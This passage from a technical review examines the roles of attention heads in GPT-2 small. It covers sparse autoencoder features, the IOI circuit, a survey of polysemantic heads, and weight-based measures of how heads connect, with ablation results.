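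There are many induction features because each is specific to one token. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues selected 586 features with an attribution score of at least 0.6 for one induction head. They checked whether each feature stayed inactive the first time its token followed a given word and became active when that word appeared again. Of the 586, 450 passed in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 features that were only weakly related to the head. The same approach identified 117 induction features among the 158 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small that scored at least 0.5 for L6H9. A complete set would need 50,257 features, one for each token in the vocabulary, which is more than any of the twelve SAEs has.

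### Testing the "board" feature

A description based on the examples where a feature is most active could be wrong about its other examples. Kissane and colleagues thoroughly tested one description, of a GELU-2L feature that seemed to mean "'board' comes next by induction". If the description is right, the feature should be active on the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black", and on any other repeated token that came just before "board" the first time.

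They wrote a simple rule to detect this pattern and compared it with the feature. The pattern was almost always present when the feature was strongly active, but weak activations included many false positives. Some of these were looser cases of induction that the rule missed. Others may have occurred because an SAE with 16,384 features must combine several to represent something that has no feature of its own.

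To test sensitivity, they searched a million tokens for places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive, and found 68. In these cases "board" was an unlikely continuation, often because the text gave a stronger reason to repeat another token. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of cases where the pattern was present and the feature was active. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, the team's first report on the method, gives a correlation of only 0.50 between the feature and the rule, which suggests that either the rule or the description is quite rough.

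Kissane and colleagues also tried to make the feature activate wrongly. It was inactive when the model predicted "board" for another reason, as after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it became active once they put "chalkboard" earlier in the text. When they removed the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss came from cases where "board" was the correct next token. A single induction head explained 94% of the variation in the feature's activation. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most features in GPT-2 small, which people have judged only from examples.

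### Features that several heads share

Three heads in the last layer of GELU-2L, by contrast, each explain more than 10% of the variation in the "Which" feature's activation, and all three mainly bring information from "Which". This could be attention head superposition, but the heads do not attend in quite the same way. When "Which" occurs twice, one head attends mostly to the later occurrence while another attends about equally to both. The analysis did not establish whether the heads jointly write one signal or each write a slightly different one that the SAE merged.

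The concept is not very clear. Several heads might do the same thing and add their outputs, or they might together do something that none does alone. The team suggested that most heads have many roles and that each role belongs to several heads. If one head misfires because of one of its other roles, the rest are unlikely to misfire at the same time. This would explain why so many heads copy names in the IOI task, but nobody has tested it there.

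He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for superposition by replacing the original heads. Their method, Lorsa, trains about 6,000 small heads to reproduce an attention layer's output, with 64 active on each token. Each small head reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so it can move only one kind of information. In Pythia-160M, which has twelve heads per layer like GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the small heads corresponded to parts of several original heads. One small head that predicts "you" by induction was split almost equally between two original heads that also perform induction.

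He and colleagues trained Lorsa on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, so the figure of a quarter may not hold for GPT-2 small. But if it is even roughly right, a list that assigns each behavior to one head will divide some behaviors incorrectly.

### Failures on the IOI task

The IOI task tests the SAEs more strictly than average loss does, because researchers know what information the heads involved carry. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction. The logit difference between the right and wrong names stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6, fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8, and rose for layers 9 to 11.

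The model's predictions as a whole had moved far from normal, even though the rise in logit difference looks like an improvement. Kissane and colleagues suspected that the late SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, such as L10H7, which lower the logit of the correct name. A reconstruction that loses these heads' output would raise the logit difference without representing the layer well.

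The problem remained when the team replaced the outputs of several layers at once with SAE reconstructions, grouping the layers by the roles of their heads in the IOI circuit. The reconstructions were good enough for the previous-token and induction heads, but not for the S-inhibition heads or the name movers, so the team could not trace the whole task through SAE features. In the middle layers, where the reconstructions were good enough, the features showed that the model represents which name came before "and".

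High general scores don't guarantee success on this task. The layer 0 SAE fails on it despite having the best loss recovered, 99%, and being tied for the highest interpretability, 97%. To explain the late layers' results, Kissane and colleagues proposed that the middle layers use general features such as "this token is a repeat", while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. The "Vaughan" feature is active on about one token in 100,000, so an SAE has few chances to learn such features, and missing them adds little to its average loss.

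Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a way to measure how much better a dictionary of features could do. They built a dictionary by hand for the IOI heads, using the name of the indirect object, the name of the subject and which came first. For example, the vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true minus the average over all prompts. They reconstructed each activation as the overall average plus three such vectors.

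These supervised dictionaries passed three tests. The model could do the task with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. Removing the reconstructions and leaving only the error hurt performance about as much as mean ablation. Replacing one vector with another, such as the vector for "Mary" with the one for "Anna", usually changed the prediction in the same way as changing the name in the prompt.

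SAEs trained on ordinary web text did poorly on the first two tests, while SAEs trained on IOI sentences did well. Standard SAEs were far worse than the supervised dictionaries for editing names and positions, even when trained on IOI sentences. Two newer designs came close to the dictionaries: gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and top-K SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features.

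The failures therefore come at least partly from the SAE's training data and design rather than from the heads. However, training an SAE on one task cannot produce a general description, because the SAE learns only about that task.

Makelov and colleagues also found systematic gaps in what SAEs learn. The queries of L10H0 contain both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet with their best settings, SAEs found a reasonably accurate feature for 85% of the indirect objects but only 10% of the subjects. The vectors for the indirect objects are slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the subjects. A slightly longer vector can therefore cause an SAE to miss other information that the head uses. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning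 of their own, so the number of features is a poor measure of how many roles a head has.

### How far to trust the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual scores distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, even though the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design, top-K, recovered 43%.

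They then trained SAEs on two real language models while holding either the feature directions or the vectors that determine when features are active at or near random values. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. People can evidently find a clear pattern in the examples for a feature even when its direction is close to random, so the fact that 80% of features in GPT-2 small were judged interpretable is weak evidence that the model uses those directions.

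This result comes from the residual streams of larger models and does not seem to carry over fully to attention SAEs. When Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's directions at random values, it became much worse at editing names in IOI. A test based on known variables can apparently detect a difference that the general scores miss.

A random direction in 768 dimensions would almost always give each head an attribution score between 0.06 and 0.11, so L7H9's score of 0.49 must reflect something the SAE learned about how the heads' outputs vary. The score does not show that the feature's description is right. Checking that requires an intervention or a test like the one for "board".

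### Explaining where heads attend

An SAE trained on z describes what heads write but not the QK circuit. Kissane and colleagues began to include that circuit in their analysis of L9H9, a name mover. They multiplied layer 5 features by the weights of L8H6, an S-inhibition head, and then by L9H9's QK circuit, to see how each feature affects attention to features at the names. Just eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this part of the attention score for the second name.

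These pairs lowered attention to the second name when it was the repeated one, as the term "S-inhibition" implies, but raised attention to it when it was the indirect object. L8H6 therefore sometimes helps by increasing attention to the right name as well as by reducing attention to the wrong one.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built this kind of analysis into a tool. It splits a head's attention score into pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to, and splits the head's output in a similar way. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. One early head in that model connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. These three behaviors formed separate clusters in the head's queries,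 keys and outputs, so the team was fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

Another head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but also picks out the sentiment of a review and the next speaker in a dialogue. These uses involve completely different features, but the head's key weights map features for "the relevant content" in different settings close together, and its OV circuit always copies what the head attends to. Luger and colleagues' best guess was that the head does only one thing. Someone who looked only at its output features could easily have counted several roles, and could make the same mistake with the heads of GPT-2 small.

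Other recent methods divide the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a layer's query and key matrices into simple components, so that each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of them. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, train weight components together with features. Each component has a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a feature that indicates when it is active. They recovered components for several roles in the IOI task without using the known circuit in training. A component of L3H0 that detects repeated names and an induction component of L5H5 both feed into L8H6, as the original study of the circuit had found by path patching. This agreement on the model's best-known circuit is encouraging, but the method has not yet produced descriptions of the heads whose roles are unknown.

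## The survey of all 144 heads by their features

Kissane and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for every layer to look for the role of each head in GPT-2 small, including the many that had not stood out in studies of particular tasks. They estimated that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, based on one person's reading of ten features per head.

### How the survey worked

For each of the 144 heads, Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the two lead authors, took the ten features with the highest attribution scores, read the examples for each feature and grouped the features by concept. A group that covered most of the ten suggested a role for the head.

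In all ten of L8H1's features, the head moves information from an earlier preposition, such as "with", "from" or "to", and the feature raises that preposition's logit. Kissane and colleagues therefore described L8H1 as a preposition mover, a role not previously reported. L7H5 is more typical, in that some of its features track family relationships but the ten have no common theme.

The survey covered ten features for each of the 144 heads, or 1,440 in total, which is about 0.4% of all the features in the twelve autoencoders. The team acknowledged spending little time on each head and reading the examples fairly superficially.

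Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads other researchers had studied, so the known heads provided a partly blind test. *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024), an early account of the survey, reported that the labels matched the known roles of nine heads: five induction heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10), the previous-token head L4H11, the duplicate-token head L3H0, the successor head L9H1 and the copy suppression head L10H7. For L6H9, all ten features concerned induction.

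Nine of L11H4's ten features copy a single letter from earlier in the text, and L10H10's features complete capital letters. This fits García-Carrasco and colleagues' finding that both heads copy initials when GPT-2 small completes acronyms. Eight of L3H0's ten features concern repeated tokens, which supports its older label over Balogh's proposal that it attends to the whole prefix.

These matches are good evidence that the method picks up real behavior. They are weaker evidence that it labels previously unstudied heads correctly, because familiar roles are easier to recognize. For example, Krzyzanowski could have known that duplicate-token heads exist without knowing that L3H0 was one.

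### From single words to concepts

In layers 0 to 3, most features represent single tokens, pairs of tokens or short phrases. The top six features of L0H1 all represent variants of "of". L2H3 handles short phrases that follow a word like "both" or "every", or a word of place or time such as "after". A few early heads also track the subject of a text. Six of L0H8's ten features do this, including one for text about cars.

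In layers 4 to 9, the groups relate more to grammar and meaning. L6H3 tracks active verbs after a comma, and L8H5 handles two-part constructions such as "either A or B". L9H2 completes phrases about subjects such as death, diagnosis and safety.

Layer 10 still has groups of this kind. L10H5, for example, deals with tense and with hypothetical statements ("would have"). Other heads are more mechanical, such as L10H4, which supplies the colon in a time and the hyphen in a phone number. Layer 11 mostly makes small grammatical adjustments and completes pairs of tokens, although L11H3 tracks context over long distances.

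In the early account, robertzk summarized this as features becoming more abstract up to layer 9 and less abstract afterward. The trend is plausible, since early heads have little earlier computation to use and the last layer's output must predict a particular next token. But nobody defined or measured abstraction, and simple features for single tokens and web addresses still appear in the later layers.

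The heads in layers 5 and 6 were the hardest to describe, apart from the induction heads. This is a little surprising, because the team had judged more of the features interpretable in those layers than in layer 8. People could probably understand each feature but could not find a theme that connected a head's top ten features.

### Ninety percent or eighty-two

Kissane and colleagues sorted the heads into four classes. Their table gives percentages. Subtracting the counts for the first three classes from 144 leaves 118 heads in the fourth.

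| Class | Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibly monosemantic | all related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Plausibly monosemantic, with minor exceptions | all but one or two related | 8 | 5.6% |
| Plausibly bisemantic | two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Polysemantic | any other mixture | 118 | 81.9% |

The figure of about 90% includes every head outside the first class, which is 130 of 144, or 90.3%. The figure of 82% includes only the last class. It is at least as reasonable to count the last two classes as polysemantic, which gives 122 heads, or 85%. A head with two unrelated roles is polysemantic by the usual definition, but a head with nine related features and one unrelated feature may well have a single role.

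The paper's list of notable heads marks eleven whose ten features all fit one group: L1H5, L2H9, L3H2, L4H11, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10, L8H1, L9H0, L9H9 and L10H10. An earlier version of the list also marked L2H3 and L4H7. Some of these heads, such as L4H11 and L6H9, have familiar roles. Others have roles that researchers probably would not have looked for. L2H9, for example, follows the mention of an entity with a description of what it did.

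Kissane and colleagues called their estimate a lower bound, because the method is better at ruling out a single role than at confirming one. It is a lower bound only if the feature that seems unrelated to the others is real and the reader has not missed a connection. They conceded that an autoencoder may learn a misleading feature and that some patterns may be too abstract to notice in ten features. The true share of polysemantic heads could therefore be below 90% as well as above it.

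### What ten features leave out

A reader who sees only ten of a head's features can easily miss a second role. If a tenth of the head's features belong to that role, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen features does is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If a fifth belong to it, the chance is 11%. Even a perfect reader would therefore miss some second roles, so the fourteen candidates probably include heads with more than one role.

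However, the ranking itself biases the top ten toward things that one head does alone, because a feature scores highly for a head if the other eleven heads in the layer contribute little to it. For example, the name-mover feature for "Vaughan" scores only 0.27 for L9H9 because L9H6 shares it. The score also does not account for how often a feature is active, so a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens can outrank one that is active in every sentence.

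This may be one reason why the top features of some heads in the IOI circuit did not reflect their known roles. Wang and colleagues identified L7H9 as one of four S-inhibition heads, but eight of its top ten features concern phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "because" and "for which". L0H1 is a duplicate-token head in the same circuit and responded more selectively to repeated words than any other head Balogh tested, but its label is about "of".

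The paper's list of notable heads includes 11 of the 26 IOI heads. Its labels for five of them (L3H0, L4H11, L5H5, L6H9 and L9H9) clearly match their IOI roles. The list is a selection, so a head's absence from it means little.

The team's explanation was that the IOI roles are probably not these heads' main tasks. That is plausible for L7H9, since sentences like those in the IOI task are a tiny part of ordinary text. But the autoencoders may also be at fault. L0H1 and L7H9 are in two of the layers where replacing the attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction noticeably hurt performance on IOI. A third possibility is that features for these roles might be split among several heads and rank low for each. L7H3 is also an S-inhibition head in layer 7, and L0H5 and L0H10 also respond to repeated tokens in layer 0. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

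### Removing L10H2

A list of unrelated features is indirect evidence that a head does several things, since the model might make little use of them. Kissane and colleagues checked one head, L10H2, without autoencoders. Its top features had suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses, and their ablation experiment showed that it was more important for each behavior than any other layer 10 head.

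They wrote a set of prompts for each. Prompts in the first set contain a noun and a digit, then some other text, then the noun again, so that the model can predict the same digit. In ordinary text, "Image 2/8" might be followed later by "Image 5/", and the model should predict another "8". Prompts in the second set contain a shortened web address of the kind Twitter uses, and the model must predict the characters of its identifier. They zero-ablated each head in the layer in turn and compared the average changes in loss.

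The result is convincing evidence that L10H2 contributes to both behaviors. Zeroing a head can do damage just by removing a constant that later layers depend on, but that explanation would also have to account for the smaller effects of the layer's other heads on both tasks. The result also means that the survey gave a useful prediction about this head.

It is much weaker evidence for the figure of 90%. The team reported a test of this kind for only one head, which they chose because its features seemed to show two distinct behaviors. They tried to check other heads by finding examples of the proposed behaviors in ordinary web text, but the results were messier, partly because their descriptions were too broad, such as "succession" for a head that handled only whole numbers.

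The experiment also doesn't show what L10H2 does in the two cases. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a head is important without showing its function. The two tasks look quite different, since the digit is already in the text and the identifier is not. A single description might still cover both, perhaps that L10H2 helps with strings of characters that are not words.

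*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses ablation to define polysemantic heads. The researchers took pairs of images or videos that differ in one property, such as color or shape, and measured how much removing a head changed the similarity between the model's representations of the two. They called a head polysemantic if the change exceeded a threshold for more than one property.

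This kind of definition is easy to apply, and with digits and web addresses as the properties, it would probably count L10H2 as polysemantic. It would probably also count L9H9, which contributes to the IOI task by copying names and to the acronym task by copying letters. But the survey placed L9H9 among the heads with a single role, copying, most often of names. Counting the tasks that suffer when a head is removed can therefore make the head seem polysemantic even if it does the same thing in each.

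### Many contexts or one role

The same disagreement arises over L5H10. All ten of its features respond to the subject of the surrounding text and raise the logits of words related to that subject. Because some of the subjects are unrelated, Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues noted that one could just as well call it a general "context" head with one role.

The survey does not seem to have treated such cases consistently. The features of L9H0 concern, among other things, what is happening to time, where someone's focus should be, and actions involving the eyes. These are at least as varied as different subjects of text, but L9H0 is marked as having a single group, labelled as tracking specific concepts. Because there was only one annotator and no second reading, there is no way to tell how many of the 118 heads would change class if someone else grouped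 the features.

Using more readers would reduce the noise but would not settle how general a group should be. Kissane and colleagues described polysemanticity as a spectrum, with a head that has two roles closer to having one role than a head with ten is. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) goes further and objects to discrete names for types of heads, arguing that they are too crude to show how different heads are related.

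### Two heads in a newer model

A better way to decide is to examine the mechanism, as Luger and colleagues did with HeadVis in Claude Haiku 3.5. The head with three behaviors and the answer-selecting head that they studied illustrate the two possibilities.

For the first head, which connects line breaks and joins the parts of years and long words, Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most. They used principal component analysis to project each set onto the few directions in which it varied most, and found the three clusters there. The three behaviors accounted for most of the examples they examined.

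The clusters suggest that the head processes the three behaviors differently, though it could have treated different-looking tokens in the same way. The team treated the method as a source of hypotheses, since clusters can differ in ways that do not affect the attention scores. Their description of the years was incomplete. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the examples.

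The second head selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained such a question. Its uses are so separate that its feature for an upcoming multiple-choice answer is never active at the same time as its feature for the sentiment of a review.

However, its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. The features that its key weights bring close to "correct answer" all indicate that some piece of content is the relevant one, but they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. In the first head, by contrast, the features closest to a year were all about years.

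The team was not fully convinced that the second head's only function is to find the content the model is about to repeat, because they had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test against the rest. Luger and colleagues proposed a stronger test of polysemanticity, which would replace one head with several, each performing one behavior, and check that together they reproduce the original. They did not carry out this test.

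### What this means for the survey

The second head suggests how the survey could have overcounted. An autoencoder feature writes in a single direction, so an operation that maps many inputs to many outputs, such as copying or finding the next item in a series, must appear as many features. Kissane and colleagues could recognize L6H9's features as one role because they already knew about induction. If another head applied an equally general but unfamiliar rule, its ten features might look like ten unrelated subjects.

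Some rules are also hard to see from the tokens alone. One of the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. It was performing induction by matching the sounds of the words instead of the words themselves. Another head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had written information about Zambia at "a" after reading the name of a Zambian charity. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. In controlled sentences, the later head attended from a country to the one listed city that was not in that country.

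The first head supports the survey's general conclusion, because it shows that a head can have several separate behaviors. This is also to be expected, since a head can write in many directions, while an MLP neuron writes along only one. If a neuron has two meanings, later components need other neurons to tell them apart. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 dimensions, so it could put information about digits in one direction and information about web addresses in another. Luger and colleagues therefore pointed out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, in which features overlap because there are more of them than dimensions.

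Nobody has applied these tests to the 118 heads classed as polysemantic. L5H10 would be a good place to start because the question is already clear. It has one role if its key weights bring unrelated subjects together and its OV circuit treats them alike. Otherwise, it has several roles.

### Counts by other methods

Other counts also depend on how broadly a role is defined. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, passed token embeddings through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the output favored related tokens. In most models, they counted a head as mapping countries to capitals if the right capital ranked in the top ten tokens for at least 15% of the countries. They tested 20 such relations in four categories: algorithmic operations, knowledge, language and translation.

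In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 38% of the heads with at least one of these relations had relations from more than one category. This is far below 90%, but the test used only four broad categories, which can hide many differences that someone reading a head's features would notice, and its 20 relations leave out most of what heads might do. Elhelo and Geva also examined heads with known roles, including the name movers of GPT-2 small, and found additional functions in all of them, including L9H9, one of the survey's candidates for a single role.

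The share was lower in most larger models, at 20% in two Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports the opposite trend, that each head has more functions in larger models. Either way, figures for large models are a poor guide to GPT-2 small.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) includes a census of all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B, covering 102,400 positions in passages from four novels. At each position, Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations by the location of the attended tokens. The operations included attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 places back, to an earlier copy of the current token and to the token after that copy. Oskin left out the 60% of all attention that went to sinks, the tokens a head attends to when it has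 nothing to contribute.

The median head's most common operation accounted for 23% of its remaining attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, because attention to the current token, the previous token and other nearby tokens now fell into one family. Oskin concluded that every head runs several operations at once, and suggested that earlier studies had found purer heads because they used broader categories.

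The census and the survey measure different things, and a low census score doesn't necessarily mean that a head has several functions. An average of 23% could come from a head that divides its attention among operations at every position, or from one that concentrates on different operations at different times. More importantly, most of the operations are defined by distance, and a head with one function may need to attend at many distances. Such a census would probably count L4H11 as nearly pure, since on random text it puts almost all its attention on the previous token. It would probably count L8H1 as diffuse, because the preposition that head copies may be four tokens back in one sentence and forty in the next. In the survey, all ten features were related for both heads.

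## Connections between heads read from the weights

Most of the evidence so far comes from running GPT-2 small on text, but the weights alone can show which heads are able to pass information to one another. Each head writes to a fixed 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and reads its queries, keys and values from three others of the same size. For example, if the subspace L4H11 writes to overlaps the one from which L5H1 computes its keys, L4H11 can affect which positions L5H1 attends to. If the two subspaces were perpendicular, L4H11 could not affect those keys directly.

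### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure of this overlap in 2021, the composition score:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's OV matrix. R is the matrix through which the later head reads: its QK matrix for keys, the transpose of its QK matrix for queries, and its OV matrix for values. The bars denote the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product RW describes what remains of the earlier head's output after it passes through R, so the score ranges from 0, when nothing remains, to a maximum of 1. Wang proved that if the two heads' directions were unrelated, C² would average 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

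A head writes much more strongly along some directions than others, and C² weights each direction by the square of its strength, so a few strong directions can determine the score. Suppose a head writes along direction *a* with strength 10 and along *b* with strength 1, and a later head reads along *a* with strength 10 and along *c* with strength 1. If the three directions are perpendicular, the heads share one direction and score 100/101, or 0.99. If the later head reads along *c* with strength 10 and along *b* with strength 1, they still share one direction, but the score is 1/101, or 0.01.

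In GPT-2 small, each pair of heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of a write direction and a read direction. In most of the top-scoring pairs that Yamagiwa and colleagues examined, roughly ten to a hundred combinations supplied most of the score. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the scores too noisy to interpret. Pairs of heads that interact in the IOI task did not reliably score higher than random heads.

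### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced the composition score with the projection kernel, an existing measure that compares directions and ignores their strengths. If every head used 64 of the same 768 perpendicular basis vectors, the kernel would be the number of vectors two heads share. For example, if one head writes along vectors 1 to 64 and another reads along vectors 55 to 118, they share ten vectors and the kernel is 10. Two sets chosen at random would share 64 × 64 / 768 = 5.3 vectors on average.

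Real heads' directions do not line up so neatly. The kernel therefore finds the two closest directions, one from each head's part of the stream, and takes the squared cosine of the angle between them. It repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already used, and adds up the 64 results:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at 60° share one line, so they score 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 to 64.

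In both versions of the example with strengths of 10 and 1, the kernel is 1. The kernel avoids the composition score's weakness but has the opposite one, because it counts a head's main direction and one it barely uses equally. The two measures rank the full set of 9,504 head pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19. The choice of measure therefore matters most for the strongest links, which are the ones researchers want to find.

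### The strongest links

Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the 20 strongest links for queries, keys and values separately. The key links included those from the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. The query links included those from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6 and two backup name movers, L10H1 and L10H6. These query links agree with the path patching results in the original IOI study.

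Another strong link runs from L10H7 to the queries of L11H10. McDougall and colleagues observed that L11H10 suppresses a token less when L10H7 has already suppressed it, and this link could be how that happens. The links to values were hard to interpret. The kernel missed some known connections, including those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads.

To test the kernel more systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues used 36 labelled heads, 24 from the IOI study and 12 from their own attention tests. Of the kernel's 60 strongest links, 18 joined two labelled heads, compared with 3 for the composition score and about 4 expected from random links.

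This comparison depends heavily on the labels. A link counts in the kernel's favor if both heads have any label, even if nobody has shown that they interact. A link to an unlabelled head counts against the kernel even if the link is real. Late layers contain many labelled heads because the IOI study found many name movers and backups there. Two other similarity measures drew their links mostly among late heads, and 22 of the top 60 links for one and 19 for the other joined labelled heads, slightly more than for the kernel. The specific links that match the results of path patching are better evidence that the kernel detects real connections.

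### L4H7 as a hub

L4H7 had no label from the IOI study, but it had strong links to both earlier and later heads. For each head, Yamagiwa and colleagues found the later head whose values best matched its output and added the kernel score to that later head's total. L4H7 had the highest total, 228, followed by L11H3 with 181. They then looked for the earlier head whose output best matched each later head's keys. L4H7 again had the highest total, 264, followed by L4H11 with 192. They did not adjust the totals for a head's layer, which probably favors heads in the middle of the model because they have many possible partners on both sides.

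This pattern suggested that L4H7 might be a relay that collects what many heads write and passes it on in a form that many others read. An identity head could do this because it attends mainly to its own position and so works on information already there.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how much attention, on average, each head gives from a position to itself on repeated random tokens. L4H7 scored 0.358, the sixth-highest of all heads and the highest outside layers 0 and 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would score about 0.03.

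The weights suggested the label "identity head" for L4H7 before the attention test, which supports the label. But it describes L4H7 much less completely than L0H3, which scored 0.966 on the test, because L4H7 puts nearly two-thirds of its attention on other positions. The researchers gave the label to the ten highest scorers, including L3H0, which scored only 0.163.

The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, so it is also unclear what a relay would add. L4H7 might move information from directions that few later heads read into directions that many do. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not separate L4H7's contribution from what the stream would have carried without it.

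L10H7 had the highest total as a recipient when the researchers matched heads' outputs to queries. This fits its role in copy suppression, which relies on earlier components' predictions.

### A map of every pair

Wang's communication map uses the composition score, but covers every pair of heads as well as the MLP neurons. In each of the 9,504 pairs, the earlier head can link to the later head's queries, keys or values, which gives 28,512 possible links. Wang first adjusted the weights to include the fixed part of LayerNorm, which the kernel leaves out.

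Trained heads are so far from randomly oriented that a score above chance means little. About 47% of the candidates scored at least two standard deviations above chance. Wang's example, the pair L4H7 and L8H10, scored 15.7 standard deviations above chance, but this is close to the median for pairs above the cutoff. Many other pairs overlap less than chance would predict, including 65% of the links to values.

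Wang therefore compared each candidate with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, and selected those that stood out. The cutoff, meant to keep false selections to at most 5%, left 1,051 links, or 3.7% of the candidates. L4H11 ranked as the top writer to the keys of all five leading induction heads, so the composition score can recover a known connection in GPT-2 small, though it did poorly in the other two studies. One likely reason is that ranking the writers to a single head avoids comparing scores between heads whose weights differ greatly in strength.

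Heads tend to be linked more often when they are many layers apart. Wang found at least one selected link in 6.4% of head pairs in adjacent layers and 12.5% of head pairs eleven layers apart. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference, because Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the composition score favors widely separated heads more than the kernel does.

Wang then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities, groups with more links among their members than expected from each head's total number of links. It found five communities, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and left 11 heads outside the main network. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. The boundaries shifted somewhat when Wang reran the algorithm from different random starting points, and one of the ten runs produced six communities. But every run put the five leading induction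 heads in the same community as the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Randomly assigning heads to communities of these sizes would put the five induction heads together less than 1% of the time.

### Removing the induction community

The 30-head community contains the five induction heads, L4H11 and 24 others. Wang mean-ablated the whole community and several parts of it, and measured how much of the model's gain from repetition was lost each time. This gain is the drop in loss on the second copy of a random block. For comparison, Wang removed five random sets of heads for each ablation, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the ablated set.

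| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the whole community raised the loss on the second copy from 0.21 to 11.76, close to the 12.41 on the first copy, so the model had almost stopped benefiting from the repetition. Removing 30 random heads had little effect, so the number of heads removed does not explain the increase.

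The parts of the community compensate for one another. Removing L4H11 and the other 24 together did far more damage than the two separate ablations combined, even with the five induction heads intact. Removing only the 24 did less damage than removing one of the random sets. L4H11 and some of the 24 can probably replace each other. This supports the idea that several previous-token heads supply the same information to the induction heads, although the experiment did not show which of the 24 matter.

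Connections from the MLPs also matter. Wang ranked neurons by how well their outputs matched what the five induction heads read, then removed the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. This reduced the gain by 19.5%, compared with a median of 0.1% for random sets. Removing only the top 100 reduced it by 0.6%, so the effect did not depend on just the highest-ranked neurons.

The community does more than induction. Removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, equivalent to cutting the probability of each correct token by about 40%. The 94.7% result is also weaker evidence for the map as a whole than it may appear. Wang chose this community because attention tests had already shown that it contained the induction heads. The weights determined its boundary but did not reveal its function. Wang did not ablate the other four communities, so their functions are unknown. It is also unclear whether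 removing another closely linked group of similar size would damage copying.

### From possible links to actual signals

A strong link shows that one head's output could affect another, but the link may not be used on a given text. For example, the earlier head might write a suitable signal only at positions that the later head ignores. The weights also don't directly show what the signal means. Finding out whether the link is used and what the signal means requires running the model.

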